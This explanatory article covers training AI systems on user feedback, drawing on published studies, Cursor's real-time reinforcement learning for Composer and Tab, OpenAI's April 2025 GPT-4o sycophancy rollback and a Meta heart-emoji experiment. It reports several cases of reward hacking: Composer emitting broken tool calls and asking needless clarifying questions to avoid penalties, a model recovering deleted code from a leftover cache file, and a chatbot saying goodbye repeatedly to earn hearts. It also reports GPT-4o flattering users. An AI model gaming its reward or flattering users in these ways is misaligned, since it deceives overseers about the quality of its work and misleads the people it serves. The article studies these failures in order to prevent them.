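People often tell an assistant what it got wrong, for example that it misread the question, left something out or should have given 40 as the total. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 88,920 ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-4 had labelled users' reactions. About 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of developers' messages. It found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of them, more than 13 times as many as had a rating. Its labels matched those of human readers in 75% of a checked sample. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

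Politeness also makes feedback harder to interpret. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) instructs its feedback reader to treat hedging, silence and thanks for the effort as neither approval nor disapproval of the result.

Researchers disagree about whether such feedback is too noisy to learn from. Liu, Zhang and Choi took conversations in which a user had criticised an answer, then used GPT-4o-mini to write two new answers. One was based only on the original question, and the other also used the first answer and the user's criticism. A reward model, a program that scores answers, then compared the two. On the Arena conversations, the answer written with the criticism won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the criticism, and 19% when it wasn't.

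They also fine-tuned two small models on each kind of rewritten answer. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, using the criticism raised the score in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and come from real users, using it lowered the score in all four, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. They suggest this may be because WildBench requests are already clear, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

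Finding the feedback was also difficult. When GPT-4o-mini searched whole conversations, it found 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were false alarms. Some of the praise was misleading, because users in the Arena data often praised a model for going along with a harmful request.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the feedback is useful and the problem is the scoring. They planted errors, such as a reversed condition or a missing step, in 500 good answers to hard questions, using four kinds of error for each answer. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised the faulty answers, with and without a simulated user's comment. The researchers repeated the exercise on 1,000 real conversations, using what the users had written. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision dealt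 with the complaint.

On the planted errors, feedback raised the large model's success from 86% to 96%, and the small model's by more than 30 points. Even being told only that something was wrong, which is all that a thumbs-down conveys, added about 3 points for the large model and 10 for the small one. The results on real conversations were these:

| Real conversations | Large model | Small model |
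|---|---|---|
| Complaint resolved without the feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Complaint resolved with the feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Judge chose the version with feedback, where only that version had resolved the complaint | 34% | 54% |

For the last row, the researchers showed the same judge both revisions side by side, without the user's complaint. It often chose the answer that still had the fault. Further tests suggested that it favoured polished style over corrected content. If other AI scorers behave the same way, the 19% and 48% in the earlier study may reflect the scorer more than the feedback.

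But the reply has its own weaknesses. Human annotators checked the judge's verdicts on whether a complaint had been resolved. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.81 on the planted errors but only 0.24 on 63 real conversations. For example, if two raters each answer "resolved" 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 means they agree on about 76%. The rise from 70% to 89% therefore depends on a judge whose verdicts on real conversations people often disagreed with. Don-Yehiya and colleagues themselves call the measure an approximation for real conversations, because addressing a complaint does not guarantee a correct answer.

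They also revised answers one at a time, without training a model, so the fall on WildBench after training remains unexplained, although a language model scored that test too. Wang and colleagues trained models on user dissatisfaction, and WildBench scores rose from 48.7 to 51.7 for the smaller model and from 55.1 to 58.3 for the larger. They used complaints mainly as evidence that an answer was bad, and had the model write a better one itself. So the noise in feedback doesn't rule out learning from it, and how an operator uses the feedback seems to matter a great deal.

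The pharmacy would still have a problem even if the feedback contained no noise. A parent who replies "just tell me how many millilitres" has given clear feedback, but a revision that resolves her complaint breaks clause 14.

### One user or everyone

A user's correction may not suit other people who ask the same question. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used Gemini 3 Flash to classify real complaints by whether they would improve the answer for anybody asking the same question, and 47.9% met that test. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these classifications, found 86% correct and 7% wrong, and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest. By this estimate, about half the complaints would impose one person's wishes on everyone if an operator trained on them all.

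*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) divides each message into parts before sorting it, since one message may contain several kinds of feedback. Suppose a customer asks how to store an antibiotic syrup and then writes, "You forgot to say it goes in the fridge. Use short sentences, I'm reading this on my phone. And do you sell thermometers?" Every valid answer must mention the fridge, so the model should make that change for all users. Short sentences are one valid way to answer among several, so the model should learn when to use them without changing its default. The question about thermometers is a new request and gives no information about the first answer.

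The test is whether an answer could leave something out and still fully meet the original request. To apply it, the sorter needs information about what the request allows. Unless the pharmacy provides clause 14, the sorter may well classify an answer without a dose as incomplete and mark "state the dose" as a correction for everyone.

### Complaints and incident reports

A written complaint takes more effort than clicking "dislike" and usually includes a reason. Hong and colleagues found about three times as many complaints in the chat itself as dislikes (199 against 65). In more than 83% of the 2,000 complaints they examined, the conversation ended immediately after the assistant made a poor attempt to fix the problem. An operator often gets only one message from an unhappy user and no chance to ask what happened.

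An incident report describes a harm or a near miss, and often comes from someone other than the user. A pharmacist might learn from a father that the assistant gave him a dose for his two-year-old, or a hospital doctor might ask a child's parents what they had read. Such reports can reveal a serious failure even if it happens only once in ten thousand conversations, but they can't show how common it is because they leave out the cases nobody noticed.

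The people best placed to notice a breach of clause 14 have the least reason to report it. A parent who is told the correct dose at two in the morning is grateful, and probably doesn't know the rule exists. Teaching customers about the rule might bring in a few more reports, but a parent who is happy with the answer would still have little reason to complain.

### When ratings defend the old rule

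Suppose that in the first week of April, 10% of the assistant's 4,000 answers about children's doses still break clause 14. That makes 400 forbidden direct answers and 3,600 correct referrals. Parents give a thumbs-down to 1% of the direct answers and 4% of the referrals, which are higher rates than real services usually get. The pharmacy then receives 148 thumbs-down, and 144 of them are for answers that followed the rule.

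If these ratings measured quality, a referral would be four times as likely as a forbidden dose to be a bad answer. The total number of bad ratings is also misleading, because it falls when the assistant breaks the rule more often.

| Answers that break the rule | Thumbs-down on direct answers | Thumbs-down on referrals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| 10% | 4 | 144 | 148 |
| 50% | 20 | 80 | 100 |
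| 100% | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A manager who watches only the total would think the assistant did best in a week when it ignored clause 14 completely. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the parents are accurately reporting that they wanted a dose.

Instead, the pharmacy can draw 400 of the 4,000 conversations at random and have a pharmacist mark each one against clause 14. She should find about 40 violations. The usual 95% margin for a share $p$ in a random sample of $n$ is

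$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{400}} \approx 0.03$$

The violation rate is therefore 10%, give or take 3 points, which means between 280 and 520 breaches a week. At two minutes a conversation, the audit takes her about 13 hours. Halving the margin of error would require reviewing four times as many conversations.

The margin also limits which changes the pharmacy can detect. If the pharmacy rewrites the system prompt and the next audit finds 20 violations, the improvement is probably real, but if the audit finds 32, chance could easily explain the difference.

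Audits can also miss rare failures. If the assistant leaves out the emergency number in one conversation in a thousand, a random sample of 400 will contain no such case about two times in three. Incident reports and targeted searches for words like "swallowed" are better ways to look for rare and dangerous failures. The audit also covers only conversations that software has recognised as being about a child's dose. A second, smaller sample from the other 196,000 would help estimate how many such conversations the software misses.

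### Consent and privacy

All of this requires a person or program to read conversations about sick children. Hong and colleagues used logs only from people who had joined an opt-in programme, and removed identifying details with fixed rules and a language model running on their own machines. That protects users, but the people who join may differ from those who don't, so a pharmacist who is allowed to read only consenting customers' conversations doesn't have a random sample of all customers. If the company's privacy terms permit it, a program can count direct answers in all conversations without showing them to staff. If the rate among consenting customers is very different from the overall rate, the audit result doesn't apply to the other customers.

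Removing personal details also requires care here. The pharmacist doesn't need a child's name, but she does need the age, because clause 14 depends on it.

Clicking a feedback button can also reveal more than the person intended. *Who's in Charge?* reports that Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer than ordinary ones, and that the researchers analysed every turn before the rated message. A parent who presses thumbs-down on a referral may have mentioned her son's epilepsy ten messages earlier. The pharmacy should tell her, next to the button, what it will keep and for how long.

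Stricter privacy can leave questions about feedback unanswered. The researchers in the genomics study did not read the users' conversations, so they couldn't tell whether the 15 or so conversations without feedback were analyses that users hadn't rated or were unrelated to the study. The website that reviews papers records nothing about its users beyond their feedback, so it is hard to know whether 283 dislikes came from 200 people or 20.

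### Dividing the questions between users and experts

The operator can begin by listing what it wants to know and deciding who is in a position to answer.

| Question | Who can answer it | How to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Did the customer understand the referral? | Users | A short question after the chat, and repeated requests in the log |
| Could she reach a pharmacist, and how long did it take? | Users | The same short question, and complaints |
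| Did the answer follow clause 14? | Pharmacists | Random audit |
| Was the medical content correct? | Pharmacists | Random audit |
| Has anything dangerous happened, however rarely? | Users, shop staff and doctors | Incident reports and a targeted search |
| Should clause 14 itself change? | Whoever approves the specification | Complaints and audit results together |

Each week the pharmacy draws the random sample before anyone looks at the ratings, and calculates its violation rate from that sample alone. Two pharmacists independently label 50 of the conversations. If they often disagree, the clause needs clearer wording before the company trains anything on their labels.

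Staff then read all 148 marked-down conversations but exclude them from the violation rate, because they aren't a random sample. They send the four direct answers to the engineers as failures. The 144 referrals are correct under clause 14, so they must not enter the training data as examples of bad answers. They may still show why users disliked being referred. If 90 of them came after the shops had closed, the assistant could give a night pharmacist's number along with the referral. The pharmacy would then check that thumbs-down on referrals fall in the following weeks and that the audited violation rate doesn't rise.

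## Retraining on user feedback, step by step

The pharmacy's staff can read all 148 conversations that customers marked down in a week, but a company with millions of users has to use software to turn their reactions into numbers and train on those. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) gives an unusually full account of how Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, does this. It describes a reinforcement learning (RL) cycle that can produce a new version of the company's coding model, Composer, every five hours. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

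### One five-hour cycle

Suppose a developer asks Composer to fix a bug. Composer reads the files, runs some commands and edits the code, and the editor records how she responds. Cursor measures whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply, but it has not published its full list of signals.

Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens from these interactions and convert them into reward signals. A training program then calculates how to adjust all of Composer's weights to make well-received behaviour more likely. This produces a new checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Cursor tests the checkpoint, including on its own coding benchmark, CursorBench, to see whether anything has become significantly worse. If the results are good, the company releases it, and users' reactions supply the data for the next cycle. Five hours is enough partly because Composer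 usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

Coding models like Composer get most of their training in simulated environments. Training on real use avoids two problems with simulation. The person using the computer is much harder to simulate than the computer itself, according to Jackson and colleagues. The model can also sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and behaves differently, Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

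### Fresh data and large batches

Cursor had already used this approach on Tab, a model that predicts a developer's next change as she types. The editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, and she accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives the formula behind the training:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; R(s,a)\right]$$

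Here $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ is what the model does, $R$ is the reward for doing it, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ does it. $J$ is the average reward, and $\nabla_\theta J$ is the direction in which to move the weights to raise it. For each suggestion, the training program finds the change in weights that would make it more likely and multiplies that change by the reward. It then averages the results to estimate $\nabla_\theta J$. Accepted suggestions therefore become more likely and rejected ones less likely.

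The formula holds only if the version being trained also made the suggestions. Engineers call data from that version "on-policy". Suppose yesterday's version of Composer asked the developer a question in 2% of tasks and today's version asks in 30%. Yesterday's logs contain very little about how developers react to questions, so training on them would do almost nothing about the new habit. Jackson and colleagues add that older data makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. This is the main reason for their short cycle. Tab's cycle was even shorter, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

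Retraining also needs a lot of data, because a single reaction is a poor guide to quality. A developer may delete a good edit because her manager has cancelled the feature, or keep a bad one because she hasn't run the program yet. Averaging reduces random error in proportion to the square root of the number of interactions, so a batch of 10,000 has a tenth of the error of a batch of 100. Most companies would have to wait so long for a large batch that the data would be stale. Cursor can collect large batches of fresh data because it has so many users. Tab alone handles over 400 million requests a day, or more than 30 million in two hours. But a larger batch doesn't reduce systematic errors, such as those caused by parents' dislike of referrals.

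### What Cursor measured

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (time spent waiting) | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, starting rates or margins of error. If the changes are relative and 10% of users sent a dissatisfied follow-up before, about 9.7% do now.

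The share of edits that developers keep can also rise because the model stops attempting risky requests. Suppose that 60 of 100 requests are easy and 40 are risky, and that developers keep 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the risky ones. A model that attempts every request makes 100 edits, and developers keep 70. A model that attempts only the easy requests makes 60 edits, and developers keep 54. The share kept rises from 70% to 90%, but developers get 16 fewer useful edits. An operator therefore needs to track the number of kept edits as well as the share.

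Jain reports enough about Tab to make that check. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the second figure is relative, the number of accepted suggestions changed by a factor of 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, so developers accepted about as many as before and nearly all the benefit came from withholding suggestions they would have rejected.

### When a suggestion pays

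Tab learned to withhold suggestions through its reward. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns $a$, a rejected one costs $b$, and showing nothing earns zero. If the developer accepts with probability $p$, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

$$pa - (1-p)b,$$

which is above zero exactly when

$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

Jain's example uses $a = 0.75$ and $b = 0.25$, so the threshold is 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing in the second case. Only the ratio of $a$ to $b$ matters, so rewards of 3 and −1 would give the same threshold. In effect, Cursor has decided that one useful suggestion makes up for three useless interruptions. Its real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

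Cursor preferred to change the model itself rather than add a filter to hide weak suggestions, because the model already contained a much richer representation of the code than a separate filter would have. Jain cites an outside analysis from 2022 which found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used such a filter. A small separate model used 11 features, such as the programming language, to score each situation, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

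### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Composer did this twice. The arithmetic for Tab illustrates why, although Cursor has not published Composer's own reward values.

To read a file or run a command, Composer sends a structured request called a tool call. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, which had the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. On a task with a 10% chance of success, a genuine attempt would earn −0.15 on average, so a broken call was the better choice. Composer began to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. These calls never earned a positive reward, but they became more likely because training reduced the probability of failed attempts and never penalised broken calls.

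Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call receives a reward of $-b$, like any other failure, then a genuine attempt has an expected reward of $-b + p(a+b)$, which is higher whenever there is any chance of success.

The other loophole was harder to close. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the developer a clarifying question. But penalising every question as a failure would stop Composer from asking even when a request was ambiguous. A smaller penalty $c$ for each question would be gentler. Editing would then give Composer a higher expected reward than asking whenever $p > (b-c)/(a+b)$, so a penalty of 0.15 would lower the threshold from 25% to 10%.

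Under this simple model, the number of questions would level off once only the safer edits remained. Jackson and colleagues report that the incentive never reversed, because of a quirk in their reward function, and that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had left the function unchanged. They do not describe the quirk, but the function may have compared each edit with the average edit. As the riskiest edits disappeared, the average would rise, more edits would fall below it, and the process would repeat until hardly any edit was worth making. The engineers caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate.

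### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in production, because every step from data collection to scoring can contain a loophole. But they argue that it is also more likely to be caught. A model that exploits a loophole in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack helps reveal a flaw in the system.

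Jackson and colleagues' two examples give this only limited support. Developers who ran into broken tool calls may well have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding the examples that contained them. Monitoring revealed the excess questions, and the paper doesn't say how the broken calls were noticed. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That is correct, but reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want.

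Engineers sometimes catch cheating in simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training a later model on simulated tasks, including some where the model had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function signature. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor found these hacks with automated monitoring tools. In both production and simulation, engineers caught the documented cases by monitoring what the model did as well as its score.

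Real users provide information that a simulation lacks, and some of it comes through channels other than the reward. Notes on a Cursor talk published by AI Engineer (2026) describe how the company classifies the weaknesses exposed by reports from users and its own engineers. These reports can reveal a loophole even while the reward is rising, if users notice the fault and object to it. Developers notice when a program won't run but may miss a security hole, and people who enjoy flattery seldom report sycophancy.

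### Learning from the user's next message

A deleted edit or a thumbs-down gives one number for a whole answer, while a written reply often shows which part was wrong. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trains on the reply without turning it into a score. It is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself, called the teacher. Here the teacher has the user's next message in its input. PolicyAlign used a similar arrangement, but its teacher had a written policy instead.

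The model first answers a request, and the user replies. The researchers then give the model the request again, together with the reply, and compute how probable each token of the original answer would have been. They don't ask for a new answer. If token number $i$ has probability $p_i$ without the reply and $q_i$ with it, its training signal is

$$A_i = \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The signal is negative for a token that becomes less likely once the model has the user's reply, and training then makes that token less likely in future. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she had asked for one word. If the reply lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.03, the signal there is $\ln(0.03/0.6) \approx -3$, which strongly discourages continuing the sentence.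 If "YES" itself goes from 0.90 to 0.95, its signal is about +0.05, so that part of the answer barely changes.

When the next message has nothing to do with the answer, the two probabilities are almost the same and the model learns very little, so an operator doesn't need a separate program to find the feedback.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real ChatGPT conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. They also trained one model on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, and IFEval measures how well a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit. All figures are percentages, measured before and after training.

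| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard maths and coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

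Most of the gains are modest. The abstract's claim that other capabilities did not regress is slightly too strong, since Qwen3-4B lost more than a tenth of its score on hard maths and coding. The method still did far better than training directly on the logged answers, which halved Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score. Those answers came from older models, so the data was not on-policy, and fresh data might produce larger gains.

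In one experiment that looks especially relevant to changing standards, the researchers simulated a user who wanted short, casual answers and reversed that preference after 250 interactions. The model soon reversed its behaviour too. But the pharmacy's rule changes on 1 April while parents' wishes stay the same, so training on their replies would keep reinforcing the old behaviour. According to the paper's theory, under idealised assumptions, the method raises the hidden reward of whoever is talking to the model, who may be a frightened parent or someone trying to corrupt the system. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones, and that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over time.

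They suggest, but did not test, that an operator might add principles to the prompt that contains the user's reply. The pharmacy could add clause 14, so that the teacher's prompt would contain both the rule and the reply "just tell me how many millilitres".

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with a related technique that lets the operator choose what the model learns. When the model called a tool that didn't exist, the training process inserted a short hint at that point listing the available tools. It then moved the model's probabilities for that one turn towards those it had with the hint. A pharmacist's correction could serve as such a hint, and the assistant would learn from her judgment of the answer.

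### Limiting a lesson to where it applies

In August 2026, Li and colleagues built SLIFT, a training method based on their distinction between corrections meant for everyone and one user's wishes. It trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model.

One adapter, the Generalist, learns the corrections that every valid answer needs. It uses the self-distillation method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, but its teacher receives only those corrections. A second term in the loss penalises departures from the original model, to protect behaviour that nobody criticised. The other adapter, the Specialist, takes the request and the Generalist's answer as input. It either leaves the answer alone or proposes a refinement, such as shorter sentences for someone reading on a phone. The Generalist then makes any proposed change. Unclear remarks and requests for something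 new have no effect on either adapter.

On a benchmark with simulated users, this raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 49.2 to 55.9, while training on whole replies raised it only to 49.6. SLIFT also raised the score of Ministral3-14B from 49.8 to 53.2, while training on whole replies lowered it to 48.7. When Li and colleagues sent both kinds of lesson through the Generalist, Ministral scored 51.1, so keeping the two kinds apart accounted for much of Ministral's gain.

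Training the Specialist on examples of answers it should leave alone was also important. Without them, Ministral's IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 57.6, below the roughly 66 it had before any training.

The gain was smaller after training on real conversations, with Ministral's win rate on new requests from the same source rising by only about one point. This was partly because real users' feedback was less usable. Another language model judged that simulated users gave fully usable feedback in 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users. Operators should therefore give less weight to results from simulated users, including the reversed preference in the previous experiment. Qwen3-8B classified only 19% of the parts of real users' feedback as corrections for everyone, 43% as conditional refinements and 38% as neither.

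### Training on dissatisfaction

DRIFT, the method from Wang and colleagues, takes much less from each message. It compares the answer that a user complained about with a new one from the model, using a loss of $-\log \sigma(z)$, where

$$z = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $y^+$ is the new answer, $y^-$ is the one the user disliked, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy of the model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the new answer becomes more likely and the disliked one less likely, both relative to the frozen copy.

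When a model writes both the preferred and the rejected answer, the two tend to become more alike as the model improves. Training towards one then nearly cancels training away from the other, leaving little to learn from. DRIFT keeps the answer that a real user disliked and has the model write a new alternative each round, so the two remain different. With a 7-billion-weight model, DRIFT's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to a peak of 52.5 in the fourth round, then fell to 51.2 in the fifth and last. A rival method, SPIN, used answers that had satisfied users as the good examples and the model's own answers as the bad ones. Its score fell to 37.9 after two rounds. Wang and colleagues suggest that its fixed set of good answers had become stale.

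They also checked whether learning from unhappy users had made the models less safe, and found no increase in toxic text or in successful attempts to get around refusals. But those tests would not detect a breach of a company's own rule. DRIFT would be dangerous for the pharmacy, where 144 of the 148 thumbs-down were for correct referrals. In the standard version of DRIFT, the model writes its new answer after reading the complaint and an instruction to improve. If the complaint is that the assistant gave no dose, the "good" answer may well contain one.

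### What the operator has to choose

The pharmacy's most important choice is which feedback to use. Pharmacists' verdicts should set the reward wherever clause 14 applies, while customers' reactions can influence how a referral is worded.

The reward also has to cover every response the assistant might use to avoid a penalty. The pharmacy assistant could use referrals this way, much as Composer used clarifying questions. If a referral always earns zero and an unhelpful answer is penalized, training will push the assistant to refer adults who ask difficult questions about their own hay fever tablets. Needless referrals therefore also need a penalty.

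Some measures must stay the same from one cycle to the next. When Cursor changed Composer's reward function, scores from before and after the change were no longer comparable. The pharmacy should keep its 400 test questions and its random audit out of the training data, and it should never use the audited violation rate as a reward. Otherwise it will have no independent way to check whether the reward has a loophole.

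Cycle length depends on how quickly trustworthy feedback arrives. In August 2026, Cursor was still describing a new Composer checkpoint "multiple times a day". Jain contrasts this with most other providers, who train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers and release a new model every few months. Short cycles keep the data fresh and let engineers correct a fault within hours, but they leave little time for people to examine each version. A five-hour cycle can produce 33 versions in a week. If each one edited 1% less often than the one before, a test that compared each version only with the previous one might pass them all, even though the editing rate would have fallen by 28% over the week.

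Retraining cycles that last months give experts time to read answers and debate the standard, but the training data comes from older versions of the model, and a fault that gets through may remain until the next release. Even Cursor expects its feedback to slow down as Composer takes on longer tasks. Users may return only every few hours, and they will then judge finished work instead of a single edit.

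A five-hour cycle would not help the pharmacy. In that time it would see only about 119 conversations about children's doses, with four or five thumbs-down, and the pharmacist's weekly audit takes 13 hours. Measuring progress would also take longer. Suppose half the assistant's answers succeed and an update raises that share by a relative 2.28%, as Composer's did for kept edits. The pharmacy would need about 15,000 conversations with each version, or more than seven weeks of dose questions in total, before the difference matched the 95% margin of error. It can retrain every few months and still meet its legal deadline, because it can change the prompt, the calculator block and the filter on 1 April.

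## How training on user approval leads away from the standard

A retraining cycle can run as designed and still leave the system further from its standard. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. It agreed with, flattered and validated people more than the facts or their own interests warranted. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged such behaviour, so the standard had not changed.

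### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in a single model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

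Before release, the model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some experienced staff who spent time talking to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

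The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, ChatGPT was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts.

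In that account, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account, from 2 May, is more specific and more cautious. It gives an "early assessment" that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have tipped the model into sycophancy when combined. OpenAI believes they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data likely amplified the shift. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The explanation is much less certain than the dates and the decision to release. Neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

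OpenAI promised to block releases over faults such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, take hands-on testing more seriously, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight and let users adjust ChatGPT's personality.

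### How two harmless changes can do harm together

A small calculation shows how OpenAI's explanation could be right. Suppose a customer tells the pharmacy assistant that she feels fine and plans to stop taking her blood pressure tablets. A candid answer tells her to speak to her doctor first, because feeling fine may mean the tablets are working. A flattering answer praises her for listening to her body. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward, which covers accuracy and the company's rules, and 0.70 on predicted approval. The flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.90.

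If approval has weight $w$ and the primary reward has the rest, the totals are

$$S_{\text{candid}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.70w = 0.8 - 0.1w,$$

$$S_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.90w = 0.6 + 0.3w.$$

The flattering answer has the higher total when $w$ is above 0.5. Suppose the engineers also give the assistant a memory, which lets it praise her for three years of careful blood pressure readings. If this adds 0.08 to the flattering answer's total, the condition becomes $0.68 + 0.3w > 0.8 - 0.1w$, and the threshold falls to 0.3.

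| Version | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| Approval with weight 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.72 | Candid |
| Memory | 0.80 | 0.68 | Candid |
| Both changes | 0.76 | 0.80 | Flattering |

An engineer who tested each change separately would pass both.

The final lead is only 0.04, but reinforcement learning can turn a small lead into a large change in behaviour. If engineers penalise departures from the earlier model with strength $\beta$, the optimal trained model's odds of flattering are the earlier model's odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the flattering answer's lead. Suppose the earlier odds were even and $\beta$ is 0.02. The trained model then flatters 12% of the time if the flattering answer trails by 0.04, and 88% of the time if it leads by 0.04.

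Real reward models also favour agreement on some questions and correction on others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) takes prompts that lean towards a mistaken view, collects 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scores them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Training with a reward model that favours correction overall can therefore still teach a model to agree with the user's mistake on about a third of such questions.

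### What happened when Meta raised the weight

Meta has run something close to this calculation on its own users. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted heart emojis. Users then sent each version at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
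| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only one message in a thousand received a heart to begin with, so the 28% rise means 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%.

The farewells were a form of reward hacking. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who were still talking. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, whereas Cursor's Composer had learned to ask too many.

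A model that predicts user approval accurately can still be a poor thing to train on. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score from the model that predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. But nobody had trained those versions to earn hearts. Once training pushed towards a high score, a farewell no longer indicated that a user was leaving happy.

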